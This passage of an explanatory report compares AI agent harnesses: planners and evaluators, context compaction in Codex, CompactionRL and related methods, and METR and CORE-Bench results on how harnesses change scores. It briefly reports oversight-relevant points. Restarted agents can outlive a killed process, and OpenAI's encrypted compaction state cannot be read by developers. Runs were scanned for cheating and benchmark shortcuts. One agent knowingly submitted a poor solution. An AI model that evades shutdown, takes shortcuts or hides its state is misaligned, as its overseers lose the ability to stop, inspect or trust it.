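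The single agent's program looked right at first, but the characters on the screen did not respond to the keyboard because the code connecting them to the game was broken. In the full harness, the planner wrote a specification with 16 features spread over ten sprints. The resulting game was playable, but the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and one level contained a wall too high to jump. By Prabaker's account, the full run took about six hours and cost about $200, over 20 times the cost of the single agent.

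Both runs used the same model, and a working game is clearly better than a broken one. But this is a single pair of runs, which Rajasekaran both set up and judged, and the difference in spending makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Twenty attempts by the single agent might have included one that worked. Telling the agent to play the game before finishing might also have exposed the fault, at a small fraction of the price. If so, the result would be better evidence for testing than for methods that keep an agent to a long plan.

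Larger tests by other researchers make the general finding more credible. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) put a planner, a developer and a tester into a loop, with the same model and coding harness in each role. Each round passes its program and test report to the next. They tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, each in a different coding harness, on three sets of long programming tasks. After three rounds, every model did better on every set than in its coding harness alone.

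| Benchmark (Yan and colleagues) | Gain after three rounds, in points |
|---|---|
| GameCraft-Bench | 16.6 to 22.1 |
| FrontierSWE | 19 to 29 |
| ProgramBench | 6.1 to 16.9 |

On FrontierSWE, GPT-5.5 kept improving for ten rounds, from 22% to 72.7%. Extra rounds mean extra computation, which probably explains some of this.

Removing one part of a harness at a time shows more clearly what each part contributes. In *HarnessPro* (2026), a project on automatically improved harnesses, removing the planner from one version lowered GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, from 79.0% to 73.0%. The average cost per task rose from $1.26 to $1.42, so the planner saved more than it cost. Removing the part that writes tests lowered scores by 3.4 to 10.0 points across two benchmarks. These gains are smaller than those of Yan and colleagues, perhaps because an agent has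 fewer chances to go wrong when making a single repair than when building a program from scratch.

### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

The full harness was slow and costly, so Rajasekaran tried to simplify it. Each part rests on an assumption that the model can't do something alone, and a newer model may make that assumption false. The first attempt removed too much at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work.

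| Part | November 2025 harness | March 2026, Opus 4.5 | March 2026, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| First step | Initializer lists features | Planner writes a specification | Planner writes a specification |
| Building | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | One long build |
| Checking | The coding agent tests its own work | Evaluator after every sprint | Evaluator after the build, then after repairs |

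In the Opus 4.6 demonstration, the application builder made a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for over two of those hours without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed. Anthropic kept the planner because, without it, the generator started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

The evaluator still found large gaps. In the first build, users couldn't drag clips of music along the timeline, and the instruments had no control panels. After the next round, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The finished program had a working timeline and mixer, and Rajasekaran made a short song with it entirely by prompting the built-in agent. The song wasn't good. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked but couldn't judge the music.

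The deleted parts had divided the build into pieces small enough for the model to handle. The remaining parts mostly set the scope and check whether the application works. This suggests that Opus 4.6 could keep a build coherent for a couple of hours largely through its own trained ability, still helped by compaction and the specification outside the model. Running the same task with both models would have given stronger evidence, because the model, the harness and the application all changed between the two demonstrations. Prabaker also said that the team's quality scores are not very comparable across products or runs.

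### Whether useful harnesses run out

Rajasekaran concludes that the range of interesting harness designs shifts rather than shrinks as models improve. The main example is the evaluator, which caught important faults throughout a build with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the generator did many tasks reliably without it, so paying for an evaluator on those tasks was a waste, but it still helped with the hardest parts. A developer who attempts harder applications with each new model will keep finding uses for an evaluator.

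Later Claude models partly bear this out. When Anthropic deleted most of Claude Code's standing instructions in July 2026, it moved the guidance on testing and code review into separate files that Claude opens when needed. It also recommended giving written grading criteria to verifier agents, which resemble Rajasekaran's evaluator. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism. Beyond web applications, *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) uses a planner, an evaluator and sprint contracts to refine mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

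Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets to make up for a weakness, but Anthropic's current guidance suggests that a fresh window may sometimes work better than compaction because its latest models are extremely good at working out the state of a project from the files. The same guidance still recommends a special first prompt, a setup script, a list of tests, progress notes and Git, which together make up most of the November 2025 harness.

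Other evidence points towards smaller harnesses. Opus 5 checks its own work well without being told to, and checking instructions carried over from older models make it check needlessly. Instructions written for earlier models can also lower the quality of Fable 5's work. Wilson described a regular cycle in which developers find a weakness, add a workaround to the harness, improve the model in that respect and then remove the workaround. If the cycle continues, each workaround will be useful only for a short time, even if there is always another one to build.

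Rajasekaran's conclusion therefore seems right as a description of what developers do, but it leaves open how much they gain. New designs could keep appearing while each adds less than the one before. Two demonstrations by one developer aren't enough to rule that out, especially since the developer also tuned the evaluator to personal taste and judged the results. The conditions were also favourable. Wilson said that the full pattern mainly suits new projects, where the agent can choose the technology and the design. In an existing program, the agent would have to work within years of other people's decisions, and the harness would need substantial testing and customisation first.

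## Summarising or storing the history: OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Managed Agents

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic's application builder ran in one long session and relied on compaction, which summarises earlier context to free space in the window. Compaction works well only if the summary keeps the right details and the model has learned to write such summaries and continue from them. OpenAI trains models for Codex to do both. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers, also stores the full history outside the context window, so details left out of a summary can still be recovered.

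### How Codex compacts a session

In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to start compaction, according to Bolin. Codex now starts it automatically. Its code is public, and sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), in *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, an analysis posted on GitHub in March, traces the procedure. With models from companies other than OpenAI, it works like this:

1. The harness compares the number of tokens in use with a limit, by default 90% of the context window. With a 200,000-token window, compaction starts at 180,000. Users can lower the limit but not raise it.
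2. The harness adds an instruction to the end of the history and sends everything to the same model. The instruction asks for a handoff that covers progress and decisions, the user's constraints and preferences, the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue.
3. The harness copies the user's most recent messages word for word, up to 20,000 tokens in total.
4. It discards the rest of the conversation, including the model's replies, its tool calls and their results. It also drops any earlier summary, whose contents survive only if the new summary repeats them.
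5. It builds a new context from the standing instructions, the copied messages and the summary. A short preface tells the model that another language model began the task. The agent loop then continues.

Compaction doesn't change the files on disk, so the agent can reopen any code it has written. But it can't recover details that existed only in the conversation, such as the reason it gave up on an approach. When a user starts compaction manually, Codex displays a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

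With OpenAI's own models, Codex sends the history to OpenAI's server, which returns a shorter list of items to use in its place. The list can include items retained from the old context and an encrypted item that carries forward the model's state and reasoning. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes this item as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. Developers can't read it to check whether a rule or goal survived, as they could with a text summary. This makes a long-running agent harder to check for everyone except OpenAI, which can presumably decrypt the item.

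### How fast repeated summaries lose a fact

Suppose that each compaction keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that the fact survives *n* compactions is then

P(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ

which gives about 0.36 for 20 compactions. The chance falls below one half at the fourteenth. To keep the fact through all 20 with probability 0.95, each compaction would have to keep it with probability 0.997. Twenty compactions is a plausible number for a long job. If each one shrinks a context of 180,000 tokens to 30,000, the agent adds 150,000 tokens between compactions, or 3 million over the run.

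Real losses are less regular. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, then counted the rules missing from each summary. On average, 0.92 were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, so 69% of the rules survived the first compaction and 36% the tenth. If every compaction had been as damaging as the first, less than 3% would have survived the tenth. Rules that survived the first compaction instead had about a 93% chance of surviving each later one. This pattern may partly reflect averaging over different models, since GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted most of the rules and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted few.

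An agent can lose much of its history and still finish its task. Salle and colleagues also measured scores on tasks such as reproducing the results of research papers, using the OpenCode harness for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse once a run reached about eight. According to the researchers, the agent can recover most of what a summary omits because these benchmarks have a fixed objective and the agent's progress remains in files. The sample was small, with three research papers, two programs and two runs per configuration, but the explanation is consistent with how useful files were in Anthropic's application builder.

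### What OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to work with compaction. OpenAI's November 2025 launch announcement, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), calls it the company's "first model natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) repeats the statement. Secondary accounts disagree with each other on this point. *Codex Model Lineage* (Vaughan, 2026) credits GPT-5.2-Codex, released in January 2026, and attributes compaction in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to external harness code. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (Vaughan, 2026), published a day later, credits the earlier model.

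Even with a "natively trained" model, whose window isn't necessarily longer, Codex still detects when the window is nearly full and starts a fresh one, repeating this until the task is complete. The training presumably gave the model practice at deciding what to carry forward and at continuing from a shortened history, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the method.

OpenAI reports internal runs of more than 24 hours. It also reports that the new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, and 79.9% on a set of freelance programming jobs, up from 66.3%. But the new model also had a higher reasoning setting and other new training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of compaction training.

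Training of this kind may not transfer well to other harnesses. OpenAI probably also trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the same family, for compaction, yet repeated compaction hurt its performance more than any other model's in the tests by Salle and colleagues. OpenCode gave it plain-text summaries, while Codex would have used OpenAI's encrypted items, and this difference may explain some of the drop. Its context window was also smaller than those of the other models.

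### Training the summary together with the task

Published research shows more clearly how such training can work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's summaries among those choices.

During training, the model works in a window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the harness prompts it for a summary, then starts a new context with that summary and the last two steps in full. This compaction can happen up to three times in a run. At the end, the harness checks whether the model solved the task and applies the same reward to every part of the run, including the summaries. Nobody has to specify what a good summary contains. If leaving out a file path tends to make later work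 fail, training should gradually discourage the omission.

The method needs two corrections. Summaries are much shorter than stretches of ordinary work, so averaging by stretch would give their tokens too much weight. CompactionRL gives every token equal weight. The other problem is distance. If training handles each stretch separately, the final reward appears to come straight after an early summary, when it really came thousands of tokens later. The method therefore reduces the credit of earlier stretches:

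corrected credit = (γλ)^*N* × local credit

Here *N* is the number of tokens the model generated after that stretch, and γλ is a number slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.9999, for example, a summary followed by 20,000 more tokens would keep about 14% of its local credit. With both corrections, the larger of the study's two models scored 66.4% on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It scored 63.0% without the distance correction and 60.0% without equal token weights.

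The main experiment separates the effect of adding compaction from the effect of training for it. The table gives accuracy on the same 200 tasks, averaged over three runs. "One window" means the run ends when the window is full.

| Training (Li, Hou and colleagues) | GLM-4.5-Air, one window | GLM-4.5-Air, compaction | GLM-4.7-Flash, one window | GLM-4.7-Flash, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 57.8% | 59.8% | 47.3% | 50.5% |
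| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 58.3% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | – | 64.5% | – | 54.5% |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | – | 66.4% | – | 56.0% |

Adding compaction raised the starting models' scores by 2 to 3 points, and the full training raised them by another 5.5 to 6.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved GLM-4.7-Flash within a single context window, but adding compaction then lowered its score by 4 points. Compaction can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the model was trained. Several of these differences are only a little larger than the variation between runs, although the full method also did better on Terminal-Bench.

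The trained model also came to depend on the harness. After training with CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% with compaction in an 80,000-token window, but only 61.8% in a single 160,000-token window. This makes it hard to divide the credit between model and harness, because the model learned the skill in training but uses it fully only when the harness compacts. Zhipu has since used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

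Changing only the model that writes the summaries also affects performance. When GLM-4.7-Flash did all the other work, accuracy was 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. Salle and colleagues found that using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research-paper tasks from 0.59 to 0.43 but barely changed Claude Opus 4.6's.

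A reward at the end of a run says little about which of several summaries was at fault. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal, on the principle that a good summary should leave the agent's next actions unchanged. After each compaction, training compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token with the summary in its context, *p*, and with the original history, *q*. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

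D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the model with its full history would open one file with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, but with only the summary it would open each with probability 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.51. Training adds up these divergences over the steps that follow and rewards summaries that keep the total low. It also adjusts the steps themselves towards what the model would have done with the full history.

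For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with a 32,000-token working limit, this added 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified compared with training on task success alone. The gain was larger with a 16,000-token limit, where the agent compacts more often. A summary that preserves the agent's behaviour would also preserve a mistaken plan, which is one reason to keep the reward for task success.

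### Letting the model choose when to compact

Codex triggers compaction by token count, regardless of what the agent is doing, so it could start halfway through a calculation or just before the agent writes down a result. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfCompact, a harness that lets the model decide when to compact and requires no training.

At regular intervals, the harness adds a short list of conditions to the context and asks the model whether to compress the history or continue. The model should compress when it has settled part of the problem or is close to an answer, and continue when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must support its choice with quotes from its earlier work. If it chooses to continue, the harness removes the question and the reply from the history. If it chooses to compress, the same model writes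 a summary that replaces everything except the original task.

In the paper's example, a search agent has to identify a mushroom by confirming four clues. With compaction at fixed intervals, a badly timed summary deletes clues the agent has already confirmed, and the agent guesses "Morel Mushroom". With SelfCompact, each summary follows a confirmed clue, and the agent reaches the right answer, the Medusa mushroom.

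The next table shows average accuracy on three sets of search questions. The fixed rules act when the history reaches 30% of the window.

| Method (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 36.6% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
| Delete the whole history | 38.2% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| Summarise at a fixed point | 41.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| SelfCompact | 46.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% |

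Deleting the whole history without summarising it worked better than keeping everything. For these models, deletion alone achieved between a third and three-fifths of the gain from fixed summaries, perhaps because it removed misleading material and let the agent start a new search. Part of the benefit of compaction therefore comes from removing the history rather than from carrying a plan forward.

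SelfCompact scored 4.5 to 4.9 points higher than fixed summaries, with no change to the model's weights. Without the list of conditions, GLM-4.7-Flash could still compact whenever it chose, but it averaged only 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed trigger. This is another small overhang, because the model could apply sensible conditions but didn't reliably come up with them, much as Sonnet 4.6 used its notes well only after being told to read them. The tests covered only open-weight models, and a stronger model may not need the list.

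Better timing of summaries could raise accuracy further, at least in mathematics. When Qwen3-4B worked on competition problems with fixed summaries, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times after a summary and from right to wrong 1,009 times. An idealised harness that skipped the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. SelfCompact reached 45.5%. No real harness could match the idealised one, because a real harness doesn't know which answers are correct.

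### Session logs in Managed Agents

Even a well-timed summary depends on a guess about what the agent will need later. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps that guess reversible. It separates an agent into the session log, the harness that calls Claude, and the sandbox where Claude runs code and edits files. Each can fail or change without breaking the others.

1. As the agent works, the harness adds each event to the log. Nothing later in the run alters an entry.
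2. If the harness crashes, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from the last recorded event.
3. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool error to Claude, which can ask for a new sandbox and try again.
4. If the agent needs an old detail, it can request a slice of the log, such as the few events before a particular action. The harness can shorten or rearrange the slice before adding it to the context.

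Crash recovery helps agents complete long runs, regardless of how well the model can hold a goal. If a process had a 1% chance of crashing each hour, more than a fifth of 24-hour runs would crash before the end. A new process can save those runs by resuming from the log. Killing one process therefore may not end a task, so an operator who wants to stop an agent permanently also has to prevent a restart.

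Anthropic's published measurements of this design cover speed, not whether agents finish more long tasks. The median wait for the first token of a response fell by about 60%, because a session no longer has to set up a sandbox before Claude can start. A similar method did not improve results when Salle and colleagues tested it on the research-paper tasks. They saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as with summaries alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete record is probably more useful when a task depends on an earlier detail and the agent recognises that it should look for it. That was the case in Hatchery's and Anthropic's tests of search, where each agent had a specific question to answer.

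### Searching the history with code

Reading slices by position works when the agent knows roughly where to look. A more flexible method is to give the model the stored text as a variable in a programming environment, without loading it all into the context. The model can then write code that searches, filters or counts. For instance, it could count how often a tool failed in 5,000 calls by running a short program over the log and reading only the total.

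Recursive Language Models, a method that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in 2025, takes this further by letting the model call itself on selected parts of the text and combine the results. Salle and colleagues cite a comparison from that work showing where summaries fail. An agent using GPT-5 and compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents hold the answer, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. Most long projects probably fall between these extremes, with a few old details mattering a great deal and the rest hardly at all.

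With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also supplemented compaction with a way for Codex to keep notes from one context window to the next, because each compaction can drop details such as why a fix failed. InfoQ (2026) describes the mechanism as experimental and reports that earlier windows remain searchable, so the model can retrieve old requirements, test results and tool outputs. Codex now has something close to a memory folder and a session log. OpenAI released the feature together with a new model, so Astra's higher scores don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

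### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a natural place to look for any sudden jump in coherence caused by training a model to compact. METR evaluated the model before its release and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 to 350 minutes), up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 80% horizon rose from 26 minutes to about 30. METR judged the result to be on trend. It fell between the predictions of a trend in which horizons double every seven months and one in which they double every four.

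OpenAI's runs of more than 24 hours don't contradict this, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR's result is good evidence that the release as a whole brought no large jump on METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence about compaction, because METR obtained the main figure with its own harness. METR also tried Codex and a simple harness with automatic compaction, and both seemed to do worse, with an estimated horizon below one hour in Codex. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working, and that the simple harness did worse because it had received far less development than METR's own. These preliminary comparisons used a somewhat different set of tasks and don't show that compaction itself did harm, but they give no sign that METR missed a large gain by using the wrong harness.

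The limited context window may not have been the main obstacle on these tasks. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but additional tokens helped only modestly beyond 5 million. If most failures came from errors in reasoning or missing knowledge, even perfect summaries would have helped little. A direct test would use tasks that overflow the window many times and compare two versions of the same model, one trained for compaction and one not, each with compaction on and off. CompactionRL comes closest to this test, and its gains were several points on much shorter tasks.

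METR did test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two longer projects, a program that recommends when and where to go stargazing and a text-based adventure game. It estimates that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, counting attempts by an early version, as GPT-5 had, although one of its attempts at the stargazing program got noticeably further.

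## Changing only the harness: METR's time horizons and CORE-Bench

METR's trial of different harnesses for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was preliminary. In February 2026, METR published a more careful test with two other models and found no clear difference between its own harnesses and the commercial ones. Two months earlier, one model's score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific papers, had nearly doubled in a new harness. The weights stayed the same within each comparison, so the different results must come from the harnesses, the tasks or the scoring.

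### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR takes most of its measurements with two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspect that this understates what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. A METR researcher therefore also ran two models, each in its maker's harness.

ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe makes extra model calls to choose each action: one advises on strategy, several propose actions in parallel, and others rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. In Claude Code, the agent can also start sub-agents to search code or plan its next steps. Both commercial harnesses give the model far more elaborate instructions than ReAct and Triframe do, and tell it to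 keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in that harness than in METR's other one. The researcher added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Each model had the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

A harness can do badly just because it is connected to the test incorrectly. To check for this, the researcher read the transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex did far worse than METR's harness. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored them. The researcher also used a language model to scan every run for cheating and reviewed the runs it flagged.

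METR used bootstrap samples to judge whether the remaining differences could be due to chance. A computer builds each sample by drawing tasks at random from those the agents attempted, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set. For example, tasks A, B, C and D might yield A, A, C and D. The computer then recalculates both time horizons and records which harness had the longer one. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the set. A harness with a clear advantage would have the longer horizon in nearly every sample, and a common standard for significance requires about 97.5% of samples.

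With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were. The results make a large advantage for Claude Code or Codex unlikely, but the test could have missed a modest one.

The researcher worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, because Opus 4.5's score was still rising as the model approached its token budget. Raising the budget fourfold, to 32 million tokens, barely changed the preliminary time horizon.

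The researcher also cautioned that GPT-5-Codex might use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though probably not well enough to more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large gain for a safety test to miss. The researcher added that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, though no user was present. Small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have improved their results moderately.

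In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The researcher guesses that the model is strongly inclined to check items off a list and reluctant to uncheck them. If so, the to-do list kept the agent following its plan when it should have gone back and redone earlier steps.

### CORE-Bench and the effect of corrected grading

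In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The hardest version has 45 tasks. In December 2025, the Princeton University team that runs the leaderboard reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's standard harness. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, it scored 78%.

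The team then raised the score to 95% by correcting the grading. The original grading had marked some answers wrong because of tiny rounding differences, and one task needed a dataset that was no longer online. The scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard are 42.22%, 77.78% and 95.5%, so moving to Claude Code took Opus 4.5 from 19 to 35 of the 45 tasks, and corrected grading took it to 42 of 44. Extra spending doesn't explain the gain from the harness, because the leaderboard puts the total cost at $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent, before any savings from caching.

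Even the 36-point gain from the harness is uncertain, because the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, and CORE-Agent may also have lost points to bad grading. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later repaired the benchmark in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They dealt with 15 faulty tasks and 20 where an agent could take a shortcut to the answer, and added 10 new ones, leaving 39 tasks in the corrected version. In the table, the maker's harness is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

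| Model | CORE-Agent, original tasks | Maker's harness, original tasks | CORE-Agent, corrected tasks | Maker's harness, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | – | – |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | – | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | 100% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 51.3% | 94.9% |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrinks from 36 points on the original tasks to fewer than 8, or three tasks, on the corrected ones. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the model having a reasoning budget in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent solves three more tasks than Claude Code. Flaws in the benchmark therefore probably explain much of the near-doubling in Opus 4.5's score, although the two versions contain different tasks and their scores aren't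 directly comparable.

GPT-5.4 is a stronger example of a harness effect. At the same reasoning setting, it solved 20 of the 39 tasks when run in CORE-Agent and 37 when run in Codex. Nadgir and colleagues traced part of CORE-Agent's weakness to how models worked in it. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs. Across models, using an image usually worked if the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time if the agent had abandoned the code and used the image instead.

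Agents also succeeded more often when they repaired the original code (95.2%) than when they rewrote it from scratch (67.8%). They chose repair 82% of the time in Codex and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. Staying with the original code is a kind of persistence, so coherence may account for some of the gap, but much of it seems to come from more basic things, such as how the agent reads its results.

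### Similar scores at very different costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper, Vats and Golev (2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They kept the tasks and most of the instructions the same across harnesses.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | MiniMax M2.5, tokens per solved task |
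|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, had a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. Tokens per solved task, including those spent on failed attempts, differed by a factor of about 40.

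Differences in token accounting, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes, could account for much of the fortyfold gap. Goose reports only a total, while the figures for the other two harnesses add up input, output and cached tokens. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or about 750 tokens per turn, which seems far too low for a harness that resends its instructions and history with every call.

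The harnesses also affected how the agents failed. In OpenHands-SDK, 14 of 100 runs ended with the agent accepting a wrong solution. No runs ended this way in Goose or OpenCode, where agents more often ran out of ideas or time. A harness can therefore affect when an agent stops, even when it hardly changes the number of tasks solved.

### Whether stronger models gain less

Published results on SWE-bench Verified seem to show that harnesses matter less as models improve. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% across three harnesses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%. GPT-4o's best score came from Agentless, a harness that supplies the plan by taking the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and testing the repair, without an agent loop.

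The range for Opus, however, combines the lowest score, from Opus 4, with two scores from Opus 4.5. We can separate the models by comparing each one's score in a richer harness with its score in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines that gives the model little more than a command line. Opus 4 scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 73.2% in SWE-agent with extra tools. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in OpenHands, a much fuller system.

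Smaller gains might mean that stronger models need less help, or just that they leave fewer failures to fix. The share of failures that the richer harness removes helps to distinguish these explanations:

share removed = (richer harness's score − simpler harness's score) / (100 − simpler harness's score)

The next table applies this to matched scores from Guo and colleagues and from *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The gains are in points.

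| Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain with SWE-agent and tools | Share of failures removed | Gain with OpenHands | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% | 13.6 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% | 5.5 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | – | – | 0.8 | 3% |

With SWE-agent and its tools, the gain in points nearly halves for the stronger models, mostly because they have fewer failures left to remove. The share of failures removed falls only from 22% to 17%. With OpenHands, both measures fall steeply, which suggests that the stronger models needed OpenHands less. These are leaderboard scores with different reasoning settings, so small differences may mean little.

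A benchmark can also have a ceiling below 100%, because some of its tasks are faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores are approaching that ceiling and no longer reliably separate the best models. Opus 4.5 had not reached the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) later ran 492 of the 500 tasks with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and it passed about 93% of them. Opus 4.5 therefore had some 15 points of room to improve, so a ceiling can't explain why OpenHands added less than one point.

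Hu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On a sample of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same in both harnesses, 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, even though it had plenty of room to improve. The pattern was less regular among the DeepSeek models. Those of middling strength gained most from OpenCode, and one of the weakest also gained little, perhaps because a very weak model can't use a complex harness.

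The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better in the richer harness. On the full set of 200 programs, Qwen3.7-Max scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.6 points higher. So stronger models seem to need less help with short repairs but can make better use of a good harness on larger projects.

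Hu and colleagues also added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. On ProgramBench, sub-agents designed for the task added 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and better file tools added 4.6, while a to-do list helped only slightly. Compressing the history lowered the score by 4.9 points, and the agent took 41% fewer steps. Compression is intended to let an agent work longer, but here it seems to have made the agent finish early, perhaps because the agent lost requirements it still needed.

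### Swapping the harness or running it again

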